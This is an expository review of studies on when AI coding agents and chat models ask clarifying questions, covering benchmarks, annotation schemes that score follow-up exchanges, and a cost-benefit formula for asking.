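Agents do much better when the instructions tell them to ask. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made three unclear versions of each of 750 programming tasks: one without the goal, one without important constraints, and one with vague words in place of precise ones. They told eleven coding agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. The agents' first replies covered between 77% and 87% of the key points that needed clarifying. When told to "organize" a list by its "id" field, one agent asked whether this meant sorting, and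 in which order, while a weaker one assumed ascending order and wrote the code. But every task was unclear, so the test did not penalize agents that always asked.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents can tell clear tasks from unclear ones. The researchers had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each of 500 real software problems. The agent received one of the two versions and could question a simulated user who had the full description. When the instructions didn't mention questions, agents almost never asked any. The researchers then tried three prompts, each encouraging questions more strongly than the last. Each cell in the table gives the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked nothing, followed by the share of clear tasks on which it asked anyway.

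| Model | Told it may ask | Told to make sure everything is clear | Told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

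With a stronger instruction to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions when it needed to and rarely otherwise, which fits the default version of the short-data hypothesis. Llama 3.1 started asking about almost everything, so the instruction made it ask more often but didn't make it better at telling when a question was needed. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing under any of these prompts. When a further prompt made questions compulsory, it asked about six per task, so it was able to write questions but didn't when they were optional.

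When required to ask questions, every model solved more of the vague tasks, by up to 74% in relative terms, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full descriptions. However, the vague versions left out more technical detail than real vague reports usually do, which makes questions look more valuable. The researchers also counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that studied the code for longer before asking would be counted as asking none.

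#### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asks more often than users interrupt it. Cosmic, a software vendor, says in a blog post about the study that Claude Code asks in 16.4% of turns on these tasks and users interrupt in 7.1%. The study covers 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, which Claude classified.

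Only some of Claude's stops were requests to clarify what the user wanted. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It also stopped to get test results (21%), passwords or access (12%), or approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops. The figures show that a current agent can ask fairly often, but they don't measure how many necessary questions it fails to ask.

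Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions, but none of these studies tested that model.

### Short work and single replies

Two features of paid training data could discourage models from asking questions. People usually spend only minutes on each item, and they usually write or judge one reply at a time. These features tend to occur together, but either can occur without the other.

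| Time spent | People judge one reply | People see what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Choosing between two chat answers | Answering a model's question, then judging its next reply |
| Hours or days | Grading a finished report against a fixed brief | Working with an agent on a project, then judging the result |

If models rarely ask questions because their training data comes from tasks with short working times, models trained on data from the bottom row should ask more. If the cause is single-reply judging, models trained on data from the right-hand column should ask more. An expert who spends a week writing a demonstration report from a fixed brief may ask no questions, while a two-minute exchange can easily contain one.

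*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) argues that annotators who judge only a single reply tend to favour guesses over clarifying questions. In the paper's example, GPT-4 and Gemini each answered a question about football as if the word had only one meaning. To see how training could cause this, suppose that five annotators compare two replies. Three of them have American football in mind and two have soccer. One reply gives the right answer for American football, and the other asks which sport the user means.

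The three who mean American football choose the answer because it gives them what they wanted, while the clarifying question doesn't give them any information yet. Even if the other two prefer the question, it loses by three votes to two, and training on that result makes the model more likely to guess.

Zhang and colleagues propose letting each annotator answer the clarifying question and see the model's next reply before judging. They then score each option by the share of annotators who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores 0.6, because it satisfies three of the five. If the model answers all five correctly after they say which sport they mean, the question scores 1 and is preferred. If all five had meant American football, both options would score 1, and the direct answer would be preferred because the method breaks ties in its favour. The direct answer would also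 be preferred if the model couldn't use the annotators' replies and only two of the five got the right answer, since the question would then score 0.4.

### Testing labels that cover two exchanges

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to answer factual questions, many of them ambiguous. The models first learned to ask clarifying questions by imitating ones GPT-4 had written. Each model then produced six possible clarifying questions for every query, and the researchers ranked these in different ways.

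An existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies, produced one ranking. Another was based on whether simulated users, each with a different interpretation in mind, got the answer they wanted after replying to the question. Preference training then made the models more likely to ask the higher-ranked questions. The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines the share of wanted answers it gave with the share of its answers that were wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

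| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, single-reply labels | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, two-exchange labels | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.5 |

Labels that accounted for the next exchange worked better for all three models. But every model in the last three rows always asked, so this comparison shows only that single-reply labels are worse for picking useful questions, not that they stop a model from asking.

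The researchers also trained models that could choose between asking and answering, which is closer to the problem. After imitation alone, these models asked about 12%, 40% and 43% of the time. After preference training with two-exchange labels, they asked 56%, 57% and 61% of the time, and their F1 scores rose by 0.9 to 4.3 points. This is direct evidence that such labels can make a model ask more. The researchers didn't train a matching group on single-reply labels, so the experiment can't show how much single-reply judging suppresses questions.

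The models did not become much better at recognising ambiguity. Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked equally often but at random. It was better at recognising when its own first answer would be right.

The simulated users also made clarifying questions look more useful than they would be in practice. Even on unambiguous questions, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered at once and 38.3 when it was trained on two-exchange labels and always asked a clarifying question first. With no ambiguity to resolve, the gain must have come from something else. The simulated users already had the answer, unlike most real users, who would otherwise have little reason to ask. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have given hints.

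### Other training that makes models ask

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used the reward mentioned earlier, which depended on how a simulated conversation continued after each reply. The reward was higher if the conversation achieved the user's goal and another model judged it engaging, and lower if the user had a lot to read.

One of their examples shows why looking ahead matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks what the user wants. A judge that scored only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero when the finished work was checked, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward also counted the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher.

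Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on coding conversations, then tested it on questions about written passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, so the habit carried over to a new kind of task. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. The training made it ask more often overall, with a larger increase on ambiguous questions.

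In their trial with 201 people, training worked better than a prompt. Participants wrote documents in conversation with the original model, the trained model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. They took 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original, and 15.6% less than with the instructed one. These figures imply that adding the instructions made the work about 6% slower. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over".

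#### Labelling a question as the right reply

A model can also learn when to ask, without looking ahead, if the training data marks a question as the right reply. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents action-based contrastive self-training, a method developed at Google. It starts from conversations in which the assistant sometimes asks and sometimes answers. For each turn, another model writes a reply of the opposite type, so training compares a question and an answer as replies to the same message.

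During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it answers when it should ask, or asks when it should answer, that reply becomes the rejected example. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if that answer is good enough, and the rejected example otherwise.

Chen and colleagues tested this on questions about companies' financial tables. In one example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities without giving a year. A model trained by ordinary imitation gave the 2019 figure, but the user wanted the 2018 one. The model trained with the new method asked which year the user meant and then answered correctly.

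With only 50 training conversations, the method raised the model's score for choosing correctly between asking and answering to 82.2 out of 100, from 69.0 with imitation. When the researchers removed the simulated later turns, that score barely changed, at 81.4, but the score for the model's answers after a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. Simulating the later turns therefore helped the model use the reply more than it taught the model when to ask, because the training data already labelled when a question was right. Chen and Sun (2025), in *Learning to clarify*, Google's shorter account of the work, also stress that simulation mainly helps a model reason about its own questions.

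On a set of database requests, imitation alone taught a model to choose correctly between asking and answering 97.2% of the time after 100 conversations. The researchers had created the ambiguities systematically, which probably made them easy to spot. On questions about written passages, where ambiguity was less common, no trained version scored above 53.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives asking and answering equal weight.

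Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) also rewarded questions without measuring whether they helped the agent succeed. They trained CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. Running the agent after every set of questions would have cost too much, so they based the reward on four checks. The questions had to ask for information missing from the request, be specific to the problem, be answerable by the user, and concern information that tends to affect success.

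| Questions from | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI after reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full description | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three tasks out of 250, but it needed far fewer questions. Reinforcement learning also added much more than imitation did. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that judging single replies discourages questions mainly because ordinary annotators can't see how much a question will help. A model can learn from single replies to ask questions if the labels or the reward already give credit for good ones.

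### When a question is worth its cost

Every question takes some of the user's time and may hold up the work. A question pays when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the cost of asking:

(1 − p) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the guess is right, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the loss from asking. If a wrong edit to slide 2 would waste ten minutes and answering a question takes one, the agent should ask unless it is more than 90% sure what the user means. If the user is in a meeting and the agent would sit idle for an hour, it should make its best guess or work on something else in the meantime.

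The formula assumes that the answer settles the matter. If the agent would still be right only with probability q after asking, the condition becomes

(q − p) × L > c

so a question that the user can't answer is never worth asking. Users often can't say what they haven't noticed themselves, as with the failed payments that had in fact gone through in TiGanEval. When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed the answerability check from CLARITI's reward, the agent solved only 24.4% of the tasks, hardly more than with no questions at all. They think the useless exchanges distracted the agent.

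An agent can also find some of the missing information itself. In the *Ambig-SWE* tests, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked questions straight away, some about details it could have found in the code. It needed six questions per task to get roughly as much information as Claude Sonnet 4 got with four.

The value of asking also depends on how common ambiguity is. Wu and colleagues' training raised the share of ambiguous questions their model asked about by 37 percentage points, and the share of clear ones by 18 points. Suppose that each question about an ambiguous request avoids an expected loss of V. If half of all requests are ambiguous, the change is worthwhile when V is more than about 1.5 times the inconvenience of a question. If only a tenth are ambiguous, most of the extra questions are needless, and V has to be more than about 5.4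 times the inconvenience. A model that does well on a test made up of ambiguous requests could therefore waste people's time in ordinary use.

Whether a question counts as ambiguous also depends partly on the standard applied. The factual questions in Su and Cardie's test and Zhang and colleagues' experiment came originally from Google searches, and careful annotators found about 56% of such searches ambiguous. Few people would want a clarifying question after every second search. Zhang and colleagues note that when a question has only a few possible readings, a reply that covers all of them may be better than asking. Rarely asking questions is therefore not always a fault in a chat model, especially when a wrong answer wastes only a few seconds of the user's time.

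Users also differ in how much they want an agent to consult them. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong to approving everything in advance. A needless question may annoy them more, but they may also catch a wrong guess more easily.

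### Whether longer work would lead to more questions

In these experiments, researchers changed the prompts, labels or rewards but not how long people worked, and in several cases models asked questions much more often. Wu and colleagues used simulated users and no human annotation, and Chen and colleagues needed only 50 conversations. Short working time therefore isn't needed to explain why models rarely ask questions, and models can learn to ask without anyone producing hours-long demonstrations.

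Judging models on single replies is a better explanation, but the evidence is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues call it speculation that such judging made commercial models reluctant to ask questions, and no laboratory has published a comparison that would settle the matter. Demonstrations written by people who had nobody to ask could also make models reluctant, and tests that give no credit for questions may add to the effect.

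Working time could still matter indirectly. Replying to a question and reading another answer might add a minute or two to a comparison that now takes five to seven, so a company that pays for each item has a reason to stop after one reply. On longer projects, a wrong guess can waste a day's work rather than cause a moment's irritation, so people recorded on them might ask more questions, provided they had a client or manager to ask. Claude Code does ask questions more often on complex tasks, but Anthropic trains it to ask, so this is weak evidence about the effect of longer human demonstrations.

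Researchers could test whether working time has a separate effect by collecting data for all four combinations in the earlier table and training a separate copy of the same model on an equal amount of each. If the model trained on long work with single-reply judging asked no more questions than the one trained on short work judged the same way, working time alone would have no effect. Current evidence suggests this is the more likely result.
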